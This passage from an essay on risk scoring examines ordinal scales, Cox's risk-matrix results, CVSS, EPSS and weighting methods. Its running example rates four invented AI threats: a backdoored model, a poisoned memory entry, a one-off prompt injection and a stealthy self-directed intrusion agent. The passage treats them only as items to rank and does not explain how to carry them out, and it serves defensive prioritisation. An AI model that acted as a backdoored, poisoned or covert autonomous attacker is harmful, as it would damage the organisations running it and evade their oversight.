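Some commenters on Wheeler's article defend the method. One engineer sorts problems into three classes by severity and uses the product only within each class, so a cosmetic flaw can't tie with a lethal one. Others say the exercise is valuable because it makes a team think through what could fail. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first limits the damage from the multiplication and the second doesn't depend on it. The car industry has since replaced the product with a lookup table.

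### What survives relabelling

Sums can safely rank two threats when one dominates the other, meaning it is rated at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. The dominant threat has the higher sum under any labels that keep the order of the ratings and any positive scoring weights, because each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term in the other and at least one is larger. The same is true of products if every label is greater than zero.

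For example, the poisoned memory entry was rated 3, 2, 1 and 2 before the company improved its records and 3, 1, 1 and 1 afterwards. Two ratings fell and none rose, so the earlier version dominates the later one. The team can therefore say that better records made the threat easier to contain, even if it knows nothing about the distances between levels.

However, dominance doesn't settle any of the six comparisons among the four invented threats, because in each pair, each threat is worse than the other on at least one factor. For example, the one-off injection has the lowest persistence and the highest autonomy, and the backdoored model has the reverse. PTC describes a ranking method that puts all undominated items in the first group, those dominated only by the first group in the second, and so on. All four threats would be in the first group. That accurately reflects what the ratings support,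 but a team still wouldn't know which threat to address first.

Wheeler proposes a way to get a full ranking without arithmetic. The assessor writes the ratings side by side as a code, with the most important factor first, and sorts the codes like words in a dictionary. The result can change if the factors are reordered, but not if the ratings are relabelled. With persistence first and stealth second, the order is backdoored model, poisoned memory entry, intrusion agent, one-off injection. With autonomy first, the order is reversed. The method also rules out compensation, since even a small lead on the first factor outweighs any deficit on the others.

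### Cox's results on risk matrices

The relabelling argument concerns levels that don't correspond to known quantities. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that ordinal methods can also put risks in the wrong order when the quantities are known. He studied risk matrices, grids with frequency on one axis and severity on the other, where the colour of each cell gives the level of risk.

Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military safety standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spill rates count as "frequent", the top frequency level. The first machine is rated Medium because a one-ounce spill is "negligible", and the second is rated High because a ten-pound spill is at least "marginal". Yet the first machine spills 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times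 as much as the second. The matrix puts 840 spills a week and one spill a week in the same level, so most of the relevant information is lost before anyone combines the ratings.

Errors in a risk matrix become more likely when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's simplest case, in which each axis has two levels. A hazard is High if both ratings are high, Medium if one is, and Low if neither is. Suppose the boundary on each axis is 0.5, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is Medium, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. One with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is Low, although its risk is higher, at 0.14. Cox concluded that a matrix used on such hazards can be worse than choosing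 at random.

He also asked what a matrix would need to be trustworthy at its extremes. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, gives three conditions:

1. Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. Raising frequency and severity together never leads straight from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour.
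3. Cells that cover similar amounts of risk have the same colour, at least for red and green.

For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern meets all three requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. No pattern can match the real risks perfectly, because hazards with equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downward across the grid, while the cell borders are horizontal and vertical.

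Even the permitted pattern misranks some hazards outside the extremes. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 in equal thirds, a hazard with a frequency of 0.3 and a severity of 0.95 is green, but its risk of about 0.29 is higher than the 0.12 or so of a yellow hazard with 0.35 on both axes. Many published matrices don't meet the conditions. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most had assigned the colours inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

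How often this matters in practice is less certain. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had the strong negative correlation Cox warned about (−0.81), yet every infection rated medium still carried more risk than every one rated low. To produce a reversal, they had to generate extra data points from a curve fitted to the twelve infections. The low category did cover a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3. The data contained no high risks, so this was a mild test, but it suggests that risk matrices are not usually "worse than random", even though they can be.

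According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Hubbard and Evans argue in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) against all the common scoring methods that rely on judgement. Krisper recommends replacing ordinal matrices with estimated ranges of real quantities, though his research group was developing a quantitative tool of its own. In one example, he compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, although the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26 (Krisper mistakenly gives about 100). But if the assessor rounds "twice a year" up to "monthly" instead of down to "yearly", the plane scores 8 and the order is right, so the example shows the effect of one rounding decision at least as well as it shows a fault in the multiplication.

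Cox's results apply to threat scores only by analogy. He could prove that a matrix misranks hazards because frequency times severity gives the correct ranking to compare it with. There is no agreed formula for combining persistence, stealth, autonomy and remediation resistance, so nobody can show whether a given sum ranks two threats correctly.

### Can the levels be calibrated?

Some statisticians reject the rule that ordinal data allow no arithmetic. *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, an early report from the American testing organisation ETS, calls it a "libel" to say that nobody can draw rigorous conclusions from average test scores. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to rival theories of measurement, which can lead to different statistical models and conclusions. The relabelling argument holds whichever side is right, because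 the backdoored model and the intrusion agent still swap ranks when the labels change. A team that adds its ratings therefore needs some reason for its choice of labels.

A team can calibrate its rating levels so that the steps between them are equal, either in amount or in ratio. If each level stands for ten times as much as the level below it, adding two ratings ranks threats by the product of the underlying quantities, because 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, works roughly like this. According to Krisper, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on approximately logarithmic scales and add the ratings.

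The steps between levels aren't always as even as the method requires. Three successive exposure levels in the standard are "a few times a year", "once a month or more often" and "almost every drive". For someone who drives daily, those might mean 4, 12 and 365 times a year. The first step would then be a threefold increase and the second about a thirtyfold one, yet each adds one point.

Without physical measurements, a team can estimate the distances between levels from the ratings. *Scaling of Ratings*, a US Forest Service paper by Brown and Daniel, compares several methods. One, based on Thurstone's law of categorical judgment, assumes that people's impressions of an item follow a bell curve and uses the spread of their ratings to estimate the boundaries between levels. These distances describe how different the levels seem to the raters, which may have little to do with hours of work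 or money lost.

Experience in education suggests caution about such estimates. Schools and researchers use "value-added" scores to estimate how much a teacher or school has contributed to pupils' progress, and these scores need test results on an interval scale. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2012) reports that it is hard to confirm that the usual scaling technique produces such a scale, and that the estimates change when analysts use only the order of the test results.

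Calibration looks feasible for some of the four factors. Remediation resistance could be rated by hours of work, persistence by days, and stealth by the time to detection in tests. Autonomy has no obvious unit, although the number of actions between human checks might work. Equal steps within each factor still wouldn't show whether a step in stealth matters as much as a step in autonomy. A team that has measured the hours could also use them directly in its calculation instead of converting them to a rating from 0 to 3. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) takes a similar approach to hazard warnings, keeping the matrix but using probability forecasts of severity or impact, which forecasters can later check against events.

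### A score as a rule for ordering work

Another defence is that a score needn't measure anything. English football leagues gave two points for a win and one for a draw until 1981, when a win became worth three. A team with ten wins and no draws would trail a team with six wins and nine draws by 20 points to 21 under the old rule, but lead by 30 to 27 under the new one. The league needs a rule that everyone knows in advance, and nobody thinks that either rule measures the true distance between a draw and a win.

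Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, similarly defends risk matrices, saying that they bring some consistency to setting priorities and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also objects that critics examine matrices without the definitions that teams use with them in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning matrices, provided that the results inform decisions rather than determine them.

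This defence answers the charge of meaningless arithmetic, but it limits what a team can do with the result. A score of 16 isn't twice as bad as a score of 8, and a fall from 9 to 6 doesn't mean that a third of the problem has gone. The original objection applies again if the team uses the score in further calculations. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*, Jones accepts ordinal scales for rating things but objects to security products that multiply an ordinal rating of an asset's importance by an ordinal rating of its vulnerability. Jones created a competing quantitative method, but his objection is still valid.

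Unlike a football league's points rule, which determines the winner by definition, a risk-scoring rule can rank threats wrongly, because the harm they cause doesn't depend on the rule. A security team that wants to reduce harm therefore needs evidence that working in score order prevents more of it than some simpler order would. Krisper found little or no such evidence for risk matrices, and he notes that years can pass between an assessment and the event it concerns.

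### Testing a ranking under many relabellings

A team can also test how much its ranking depends on the labels by trying many sets of them. The sociologist Labovitz did this by assigning twenty different scoring systems to a ranking of occupations by prestige. In his data, the correlation between prestige and suicide rates was 0.07 when calculated from order alone and 0.11 when calculated from the original prestige ratings, a small difference. Errors in the spacing of the labels matter less in a correlation, where they can partly cancel out across many occupations, than in a comparison between two threats, which uses only eight ratings.

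For the invented threats, the test needs no computer. Set the bottom label to 0 and the top label to 1, draw the two middle labels at random between them, and use the same labels for all four factors. The results for the sum are:

| Comparison | Share of relabellings in which the first threat ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model and one-off injection | 100% |
| Poisoned memory entry and one-off injection | 100% |
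| Intrusion agent and one-off injection | 88% |
| Backdoored model and poisoned memory entry | 67% |
| Backdoored model and intrusion agent | 56% |
| Poisoned memory entry and intrusion agent | 50% |

The one-off injection ranks below the backdoored model and the poisoned memory entry regardless of the labels. The order of the top three threats is almost entirely undetermined. A team could report that three threats need attention now and one can probably wait.

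The percentages depend on how the labels are drawn, so 56% isn't the probability that the backdoored model is worse. The two 100% results also depend on using the same labels for every factor. For example, if autonomy alone has the labels 0, 1, 2 and 20, the one-off injection scores 22 and the poisoned memory entry scores 8.

The test is most useful with a little calibration. Suppose a team can't say how far apart its levels are but is confident that the step from 2 to 3 is the largest on every factor. If the factors still share one set of labels, the backdoored model always ranks first and the poisoned memory entry second. Only the order of the intrusion agent and the one-off injection remains open. This result doesn't require equal steps, but the team does need evidence that the top step is the largest, such as records showing that retraining a model takes far longer than rebuilding a server.

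## What justifies a particular weight?

Even if each factor's levels were evenly spaced, we still wouldn't know how much a step on one factor should count relative to a step on another. A plain sum counts them equally. A weight replaces that default with a number someone chose, so someone should be able to justify it.

### A scoring weight is an exchange rate

A weighted sum multiplies each rating by a scoring weight before adding:

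score = w₁ × persistence + w₂ × stealth + w₃ × autonomy + w₄ × remediation resistance

If autonomy has a scoring weight of 2 and stealth has 1, one step up in autonomy raises the score as much as two steps up in stealth. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so weights of 1, 1, 2 and 1 put threats in the same order as 10, 10, 20 and 10.

Doubling the weight of autonomy changes the totals of the four invented threats from 8, 5, 9 and 8 to 9, 8, 9 and 10. The intrusion agent moves into first place, ahead of the backdoored model, whose total stays the same because its autonomy rating is 0. The one-off injection was four points behind the leader and is now two points behind.

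The exchange rate is meaningless until each scale's range is fixed. Suppose the team splits each autonomy level above 0 in two, so that the scale runs from 0 to 6, and leaves the scoring weight at 1. The most autonomous threat now gets 6 points instead of 3, as if the team had doubled the weight. The descriptions of the levels matter as much as their number. A persistence scale that ends at "survives a restart" covers less ground than one that ends at "survives a full rebuild", so its top level should earn fewer points.

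For this reason, nobody can sensibly answer the question "Is stealth more important than persistence?" Someone choosing between flats may care a lot about rent, but if every flat costs between $1,000 and $1,010 a month, rent should hardly affect the choice. The question about threats can be answered only if it specifies both ends of both scales. For example, is it worse for a threat to go from obvious to almost undetectable, or from ending with the session to surviving a rebuild?

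### Equal weights

There is good evidence for equal weights in some conditions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares several ways of weighting the same information. It calls a linear model "proper" if a statistical procedure chose its weights to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if the weights came from anywhere else, including intuition, chance or a decision to make them all equal.

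The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in the five comparisons he summarised from earlier work with Corrigan. The "fitted" column shows the results for weights that researchers calculated from some cases and tested on others.

| Prediction | Human judges | Weights inferred from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
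| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights did better than the judges in all five rows, and better than fitted weights in every row except the one with 861 patients. Two of the rows use the same 90 students, so the evidence is slightly weaker than five independent comparisons would be.

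The amount of data explains much of the pattern. Unlike equal weights, fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample, and Dawes says they need 15 to 20 cases per factor before they start to outperform equal weights. The patient study had 861 cases for 11 test scores, or 78 per score, while the grade study had 90 students for ten measures, or nine per measure. By this rule, a team with four factors would need 60 to 80 threats with known outcomes. Dawes also suggests that an improper model is better than combining the information by intuition, even when nobody can measure the outcome.

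Errors in the weights often have little effect because different weighted sums of the same factors tend to give similar results. Dawes traces this observation to the statistician Wilks in 1938 and gives an example with two unrelated factors, X and Y. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y weight the factors in opposite ways, yet they have a correlation of 0.80.

He adds that this seems to hold as long as the factors aren't negatively correlated. Algebra shows how much the condition matters. If X and Y have equal spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between the two scores is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r):

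| Correlation between the factors | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

Among the four invented threats, the correlation between autonomy and the sum of the other three ratings is −0.96, so doubling a single scoring weight was enough to change which threat ranked first. Invented threats aren't evidence about real ones, but the same problem is likely to occur near the top of any list. Once a team has set aside every threat that another one dominates, any remaining threat that rates higher than another on one factor must rate lower on a different factor. Equal weights are therefore more reliable for sorting a long, mixed list than for choosing between the last few candidates.

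Dawes's result also requires that a higher rating on each factor predict a worse outcome, whatever the other ratings are. Persistence, stealth and remediation resistance probably meet this condition. Autonomy is less certain when the AI system belongs to the attacker, because an agent that acts without its operator may spread faster but also make mistakes that expose it. If it does, those mistakes should lower its stealth rating, and more autonomy would still be worse with stealth held constant.

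Equal weights can mean equal points per step on the rating scale, or equal weights after each factor is standardised by dividing it by its spread. Dawes standardised first, because adding raw exam scores to grade averages would make no sense. Standardising the ratings of the invented threats makes a step in stealth count 1.7 times as much as a step in persistence, because the stealth ratings vary less. This breaks the tie between the intrusion agent and the poisoned memory entry, putting the intrusion agent slightly ahead. But standardised scores depend on which threats are on the list, so adding a fifth threat could change the order of the first four. For ratings that already share a 0 to 3 scale, equal points per step are easier to explain and don't change when the list does.

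### Asking experts

Swing weighting is a common way to get scoring weights from people, and it builds the range of each scale into the question. For the four factors it works like this:

1. The expert imagines a threat with a rating of 0 on everything.
2. The expert chooses the one factor whose rise from 0 to 3 would make the threat worst. That swing gets 100 points.
3. The expert gives each of the other swings points relative to the first. A swing that is half as bad gets 50.
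4. The analyst divides each number by the total, so that the scoring weights add up to 1.
5. The analyst reads some consequences back to the expert, who revises any numbers that give the wrong answer.

Suppose a security manager gives 100 points to autonomy, 80 to remediation resistance, 60 to stealth and 40 to persistence. Out of 100, the intrusion agent then scores 67, the backdoored model 64, the poisoned memory entry 60 and the one-off injection 52. These points imply that full swings in stealth and persistence together (60 + 40) are exactly as bad as a full swing in autonomy, and a manager who disagrees on hearing this has to change the points. The method fixes only the two ends of each scale, so the expert still has to judge what share of the swing levels 1 and 2 represent.

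Pairwise comparison is easier for the expert, who only has to say which of two whole threats is worse. Each answer rules out some scoring weights. If the manager says that the intrusion agent is worse than the backdoored model, twice the weight of autonomy must be greater than the other three weights combined. If those three are all 1, the weight of autonomy must be above 1.5. If the manager also says that the backdoored model is worse than the one-off injection, the weight of autonomy must be below about 2.33. These two answers leave a fairly small range, and a third that contradicted them would show that the manager's judgements don't fit a weighted sum in which the other three weights are equal.

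In the table from Dawes, weights inferred from the judges' own decisions predicted outcomes about as well as random weights with the correct signs, and worse than equal weights in all five comparisons. He concludes that people are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but the features they had recorded did predict it when combined by a regression. Swing weighting, which these studies didn't use, may do better than inferring weights from past decisions. Still, the results suggest that a team should rely on its experts more for ratings than for weights.

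### How CVSS got its numbers

CVSS is the largest attempt to turn expert judgement into a security score. CVSS-SIG, the group that maintains the standard, lists at least seven successive base equations in its history of version 2. For version 3, its members assigned each of a set of real vulnerabilities to one of five severity levels. A hired team of mathematicians then looked for an equation that would give each vulnerability a score in the range that matched its level.

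No equation fitted all the labels. The specification therefore reports an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, the furthest that any labelled vulnerability fell outside its range. It doesn't explain the formula's constants, such as the 0.85 for an attack over a network, the 0.2 for one that requires physical access, or the exponent of 15 on one term. CVSS-SIG didn't publish the data needed to repeat the fitting.

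*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a study for NIST, tested whether the CVSS version 3.1 equation reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it. The study used 66 of the 2,592 possible CVSS vectors, each of which is the full list of metric values for a vulnerability. Those 66 cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database.

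Twelve experts from CVSS-SIG sorted the 66 vectors independently. A program showed two vectors at a time, and the expert chose one of five answers: much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. The program used each answer to decide which pair to show next, so an expert could sort the whole list by making a few hundred comparisons instead of comparing all 2,145 pairs. A voting procedure then merged the twelve rankings into one.

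Many different sets of scores would fit the merged order and the gaps that the experts had marked as large. Mell and colleagues searched for the set closest to the real CVSS scores and measured the distance between them. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The acceptable deviation was 0.20, smaller than the specification claims. When they repeated the calculation with eleven experts at a time, the average difference stayed at 0.13 but the largest averaged 0.52, so the estimate of the largest difference is less stable than the estimate of the average.

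They conclude that people can use the equation as an "opaque box" without understanding it. That is fair for the equation's stated purpose, although the method favours the equation by comparing it with the nearest acceptable set of scores. The experts also belonged to the group whose opinions the equation is supposed to express, so their agreement with it shows that the numbers represent the group's view of severity, but not whether that view is right. A difference of 0.40 can also matter in practice, since it could move a score of 8.7 from High to Critical.

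Version 4.0 dropped the equation and started from expert comparisons. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare vectors representing the groups, and calculated an order from least to most severe. They then divided that order into severity bands and spread the groups in each band across its available scores. To score a vulnerability, a calculator works out six group values, combines them into one "MacroVector" (CERT/CC, *CVSS v4*), and looks up the score for that MacroVector.

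A metric in version 4.0 therefore has no single weight. The points it adds depend on the group in which the vulnerability starts. This avoids defending constants such as 0.85, but moves part of the judgement into the grouping. Groups contain more than 55,000 vectors on average, and experts judged each group by its representatives, with small adjustments for differences within the group.

### Learning from outcomes

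EPSS, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days, derives its numbers from detected exploitation. Its developers collect past vulnerabilities, describe each one using facts available at the time, and record whether anyone detected exploitation in the following month. They then use a statistical procedure to find the formula whose probabilities best match what happened, and check it on data from a later period that wasn't used to fit it.

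The first version used a logistic regression with 16 features, whose coefficients are much like scoring weights. The model multiplies each feature by its coefficient, adds the results, and converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A coefficient of 1.1 for "someone has published exploit code" would mean that published code triples the odds of exploitation, because e to the power 1.1 is about 3. Since the coefficient describes the odds of exploitation and not just points in a score, next month's data could show that it is wrong.

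*SECSCORE* (Santana, Cogo and Oliveira de Sá, 2024) reports that by version 3, the system used 1,477 variables and a method that combines many small decision trees. With this method, no single coefficient gives a variable's weight. The paper lists among the system's drawbacks that the model is hard to interpret and that the score for every known vulnerability must be recalculated each time.

EPSS can learn this way because software vulnerabilities have shared identifiers and public descriptions, and thousands of new ones appear each year. Santana and colleagues cite a finding that only about 4% of vulnerabilities have public exploit code within a year of publication. At that rate, 25,000 new vulnerabilities would still supply about a thousand examples with exploit code.

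AI threats have nothing comparable. The nearest thing is probably the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) used it to build a risk score for AI systems. The paper reports assigning each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of 29 groups, but the counts in its table add up to only 624. The largest group, toxic or misleading output, has 66 incidents. Prompt injection has 42, training data poisoning has 31, and misplaced trust caused by a user interface has two.

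A larger incident database still wouldn't be enough to fit scoring weights, because it would contain only threats that caused trouble, and fitting the weights also requires data on threats that didn't. Nobody recorded how persistent or autonomous each threat looked beforehand, and an assessor who knows the outcome will find it hard to rate these factors fairly afterwards. The best-hidden attacks also never enter the database, so weights fitted to reported incidents would tend to be too low for stealth.

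A company could collect its own data by planting 80 harmless test threats in its systems over a year or two, rating each one in advance, and recording the hours staff took to find and remove it. With four factors, that would give 20 cases per factor, enough to meet the upper requirement as well as the lower one of 15. The resulting weights would predict how much effort containment takes at that company, but not which threats attackers will attempt or how much damage a real one would do.

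### Policy

A scoring weight can also express what an organisation cares about. A hospital that can't take its systems offline might double the weight of remediation resistance. A bank might do the same for autonomy because its board wants a named person to answer for every payment. Data can't refute either choice, because neither is a prediction.

The reason given for a weight shows whether it is a policy or a factual claim. "Autonomy counts double because autonomous attacks cost us twice as much to clean up" is a factual claim, which the bank's records could show to be false. "Autonomy counts double because we won't accept payments that no person approved" is a preference, so that weight is a policy. The bank can ask its directors to sign a plain statement of the trade-off, for instance that they consider one step in autonomy as bad as two steps in stealth. If nobody will sign, whoever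 built the spreadsheet probably chose the weight.

Dawes describes a case in which separating preferences from facts settled a public dispute. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Each side argued for particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts to support its choice.

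Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points only. The three points were stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. The resulting bullet was better than the old standard on all three points, and the city council accepted it.

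Equal weights served here as a compromise between people who disagreed, and weren't meant to predict anything. They weren't neutral, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost identical, which gave harm about twice the influence of stopping effectiveness. The weights also mattered less than they might have, because all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any set of positive weights would have selected one of those eight.

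### Two published sets of AI weights

An early code repository for AIVSS, from when the project was still a proposal, contains a calculator that gives a weight of 0.25 to ratings of how an attack works, 0.45 to ratings of five properties specific to AI, and 0.30 to ratings of impact. A previous version used 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. According to the notes, the new weights follow the new scoring methodology, but this doesn't explain why these values were chosen. The repository contains no survey, fit to data or policy statement to support them.

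Without the rating ranges, the split also makes the AI-specific properties look more important than they are. They have the largest scoring weight, but the calculator multiplies their five ratings together, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks quickly. If all five are Medium (0.6), the product is 0.078, and the group adds 0.45 × 0.078 = 0.035 to the score. Medium impact (0.56) adds 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168, almost five times as much.

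One of the five properties, model robustness, may be scored backwards. Its top level in the calculator is "Very High", and choosing that level raises the score, so a user who takes the label at face value would rate a more robust model as more vulnerable. AIVSS version 0.8 doesn't have this split and gives its ten agent factors equal weights.

CORTEX has better documentation. Muhammad and colleagues first combine likelihood and impact into a severity value between 0 and 1, then add five "modifiers" for the system's setting:

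| Component | Scoring weight |
|---|---|
| Severity, from likelihood and impact | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity of the context | 0.15 |
| Governance tier | 0.15 |
| Technical exposure | 0.10 |
| Exposure of the deployment | 0.10 |
| Residual risk after safeguards | 0.15 |

Muhammad and colleagues give severity the largest weight so that it remains dominant, and give governance and residual risk substantial weights to reflect regulatory scrutiny and failures of control. These are statements of policy that a reader can accept or reject. They explain only the order of the weights, since severity would also be the largest component at 0.30 or 0.50. Muhammad and colleagues mention expert judgement and sensitivity testing as possible ways to set the numbers, and leave alternative sets of weights for particular industries to future work.

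Their main results can't show whether the weights are good, because any positive weights would give the same ranking. They score all 29 groups for one general-purpose AI assistant, so every group has the same five modifiers. The modifiers carry 65% of the total weight, but together they add the same 0.4375 to every score, so the order depends on severity alone.

The modifiers affect the severity bands. Two groups with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438, and the highest possible score for this assistant is below 0.79. No threat to it could reach the Critical band, which starts at 0.85, or fall into the Minimal band, which is below 0.30. Muhammad and colleagues run simulations on ten of the groups, but they vary the ratings slightly and keep the weights fixed, so the simulations don't test how the weights affect the bands.

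The direction of the governance modifier is also questionable. The modifier rises for systems that face strict regulation, which makes sense if regulators single out dangerous uses. But it also rises for organisations with externally audited controls, so a company could raise its risk score by improving its governance, even though good controls should lower the risk.

### Testing how much the weights matter

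A team that can't fully justify its scoring weights can find out whether its decisions depend on them. The simplest test changes one weight at a time. With the other three fixed at 1, the order of the invented threats depends on the scoring weight of autonomy as follows:

| Scoring weight of autonomy | Order, highest score first |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Backdoored model, poisoned memory entry, intrusion agent, one-off injection |
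| 1 to 1.5 | Backdoored model, intrusion agent, poisoned memory entry, one-off injection |
| 1.5 to 2 | Intrusion agent, backdoored model, poisoned memory entry, one-off injection |
| 2 to 2.33 | Intrusion agent, poisoned memory entry, backdoored model, one-off injection |
| 2.33 to 2.5 | Intrusion agent, poisoned memory entry, one-off injection, backdoored model |
| 2.5 to 4 | Intrusion agent, one-off injection, poisoned memory entry, backdoored model |
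| Above 4 | One-off injection, intrusion agent, poisoned memory entry, backdoored model |

Threats tie at the boundaries. A team undecided between weights of 1 and 1.4 doesn't need to argue about which threat comes first, because the backdoored model does at either weight. Choosing between 1 and 2 needs a better reason, because the choice changes which threat comes first.

The next test varies all the weights within limits that the team can defend. Everyone might agree, for example, that no factor should count more than twice as much as any other. The team can then check whether one threat could overtake another by giving the highest permitted weight to the factors on which the first rates higher and the lowest to the rest. The one-off injection rates higher than the other threats only on autonomy. With autonomy weighted 2 and the rest 1, it scores 8 and is still last, so no permitted weights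 can move it up. By the same check, the poisoned memory entry can tie with the backdoored model but never pass it. The check doesn't settle where the intrusion agent ranks relative to those two.

For a team that can't agree on any limits, Dawes and Corrigan's method of drawing random weights works in an ordinary spreadsheet. Put the four ratings of each threat in a row. In four other cells, enter =-LN(RAND()), which makes every division of the total weight equally likely. Multiply, add, note which threat comes first, and repeat a few thousand times. Dawes and Corrigan made 10,000 draws for each of their examples. With four threats, it is possible to work out the exact shares:

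| Threat | Share of random weights that put it first |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 67% |
| Self-directed intrusion agent | 19% |
| One-off injection | 8% |
| Poisoned memory entry | 6% |

The 67% depends on which factors are on the list, just as the earlier shares depended on how the labels were drawn. Three of the factors favour the backdoored model, which beats the intrusion agent under 70% of random weights when the two are compared directly. If the team split autonomy into two factors, such as "acts without approval" and "chooses its own next step", and gave each threat the same rating on both, that share would fall to 41% even though the threats hadn't changed. A team that wants to influence the ranking can therefore do so as easily by adding a factor as by changing a weight.

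## When should a score include interactions between factors?

In a weighted sum, a one-step increase in stealth adds the same number of points to every threat, whether it is an agent that moves money without approval or a chatbot that can only answer questions. An interaction term lets the effect of one factor depend on the level of another.

### The condition for a sum

Adding the factor scores is right if the value of a step on one factor doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* and call this condition additive independence. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, gives a test that uses two gambles. To apply the test to threats, a security manager could compare two companies, each about to face one threat chosen by a coin toss. All the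 threats have the same persistence and remediation resistance.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | Autonomy 3, stealth 3 | Autonomy 0, stealth 0 |
| Company 2 | Autonomy 3, stealth 0 | Autonomy 0, stealth 3 |

Each company has a 50% chance of facing high autonomy and a 50% chance of facing high stealth, so a plain sum gives each company an average of 3 points from these factors. The companies differ only in whether the two properties occur together. If the manager considers the companies equally badly off, and would say the same for any other pair of levels, a plain sum is right. If Company 1 seems worse off, autonomy and stealth aggravate each other and the score needs a positive interaction term, whereas the term should be negative if Company 2 seems worse off.

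Autonomy and stealth would probably fail this test. Suppose an attacker slips fraudulent payments in among those that a company's payments agent handles. Two a day get through if a clerk has to approve each payment, and 50 a day get through without the clerk. The company notices an obvious attack after one day and a stealthy one after 30 days.

| | Obvious attack | Stealthy attack | Extra payments due to stealth |
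|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves payments | 2 | 60 | 58 |
| Nobody approves payments | 50 | 1,500 | 1,450 |

Stealth does 25 times as much damage when nobody approves the payments. In the coin-toss test, Company 1 would lose an average of 751 payments and Company 2 would lose 55.

Other factors can make each other less important. Remediation resistance, for example, matters less for the stealthiest threats, because a threat that nobody finds does the same damage whether removing it would take a minute or a month.

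Panchal works through an example from Keeney and Raiffa in which the interaction is large. A fire department wants to value the arrival times of its engines and ladder trucks, on a scale where the worst possible result is a loss of 1. Late engines add 0.16 to the loss if the ladder trucks arrive immediately, but 0.76 if the ladder trucks are as late as possible. Most of the loss occurs only when both are late, so adding separate scores for the two would give a badly wrong value for sending either one faster.

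If a team only wants to rank threats, a weaker condition is enough. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, defines this condition, preferential independence, as holding for a group of factors when the order of preference among outcomes that differ only on those factors doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the other factors. If it holds for every group, and there are at least three factors on continuous scales, the team can rank threats correctly by adding factor scores, though it may first have to change the spacing between the levels of each factor.

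To check whether a score needs interactions, the manager can test whether the trade-off between two factors changes with a third. For example, the manager might accept one extra step of persistence in exchange for one step less of autonomy when the threat is obvious, but insist on two steps less when it is well hidden. In that case, changing the spacing between levels on each factor's scale cannot make a simple sum match the manager's judgments.

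### Four formulas

With P, S, A and R for the four ratings and w for the coefficients, the main options are:

| Form | Formula | Coefficients to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁P + w₂S + w₃A + w₄R | 4 |
| Product | P × S × A × R | 0 |
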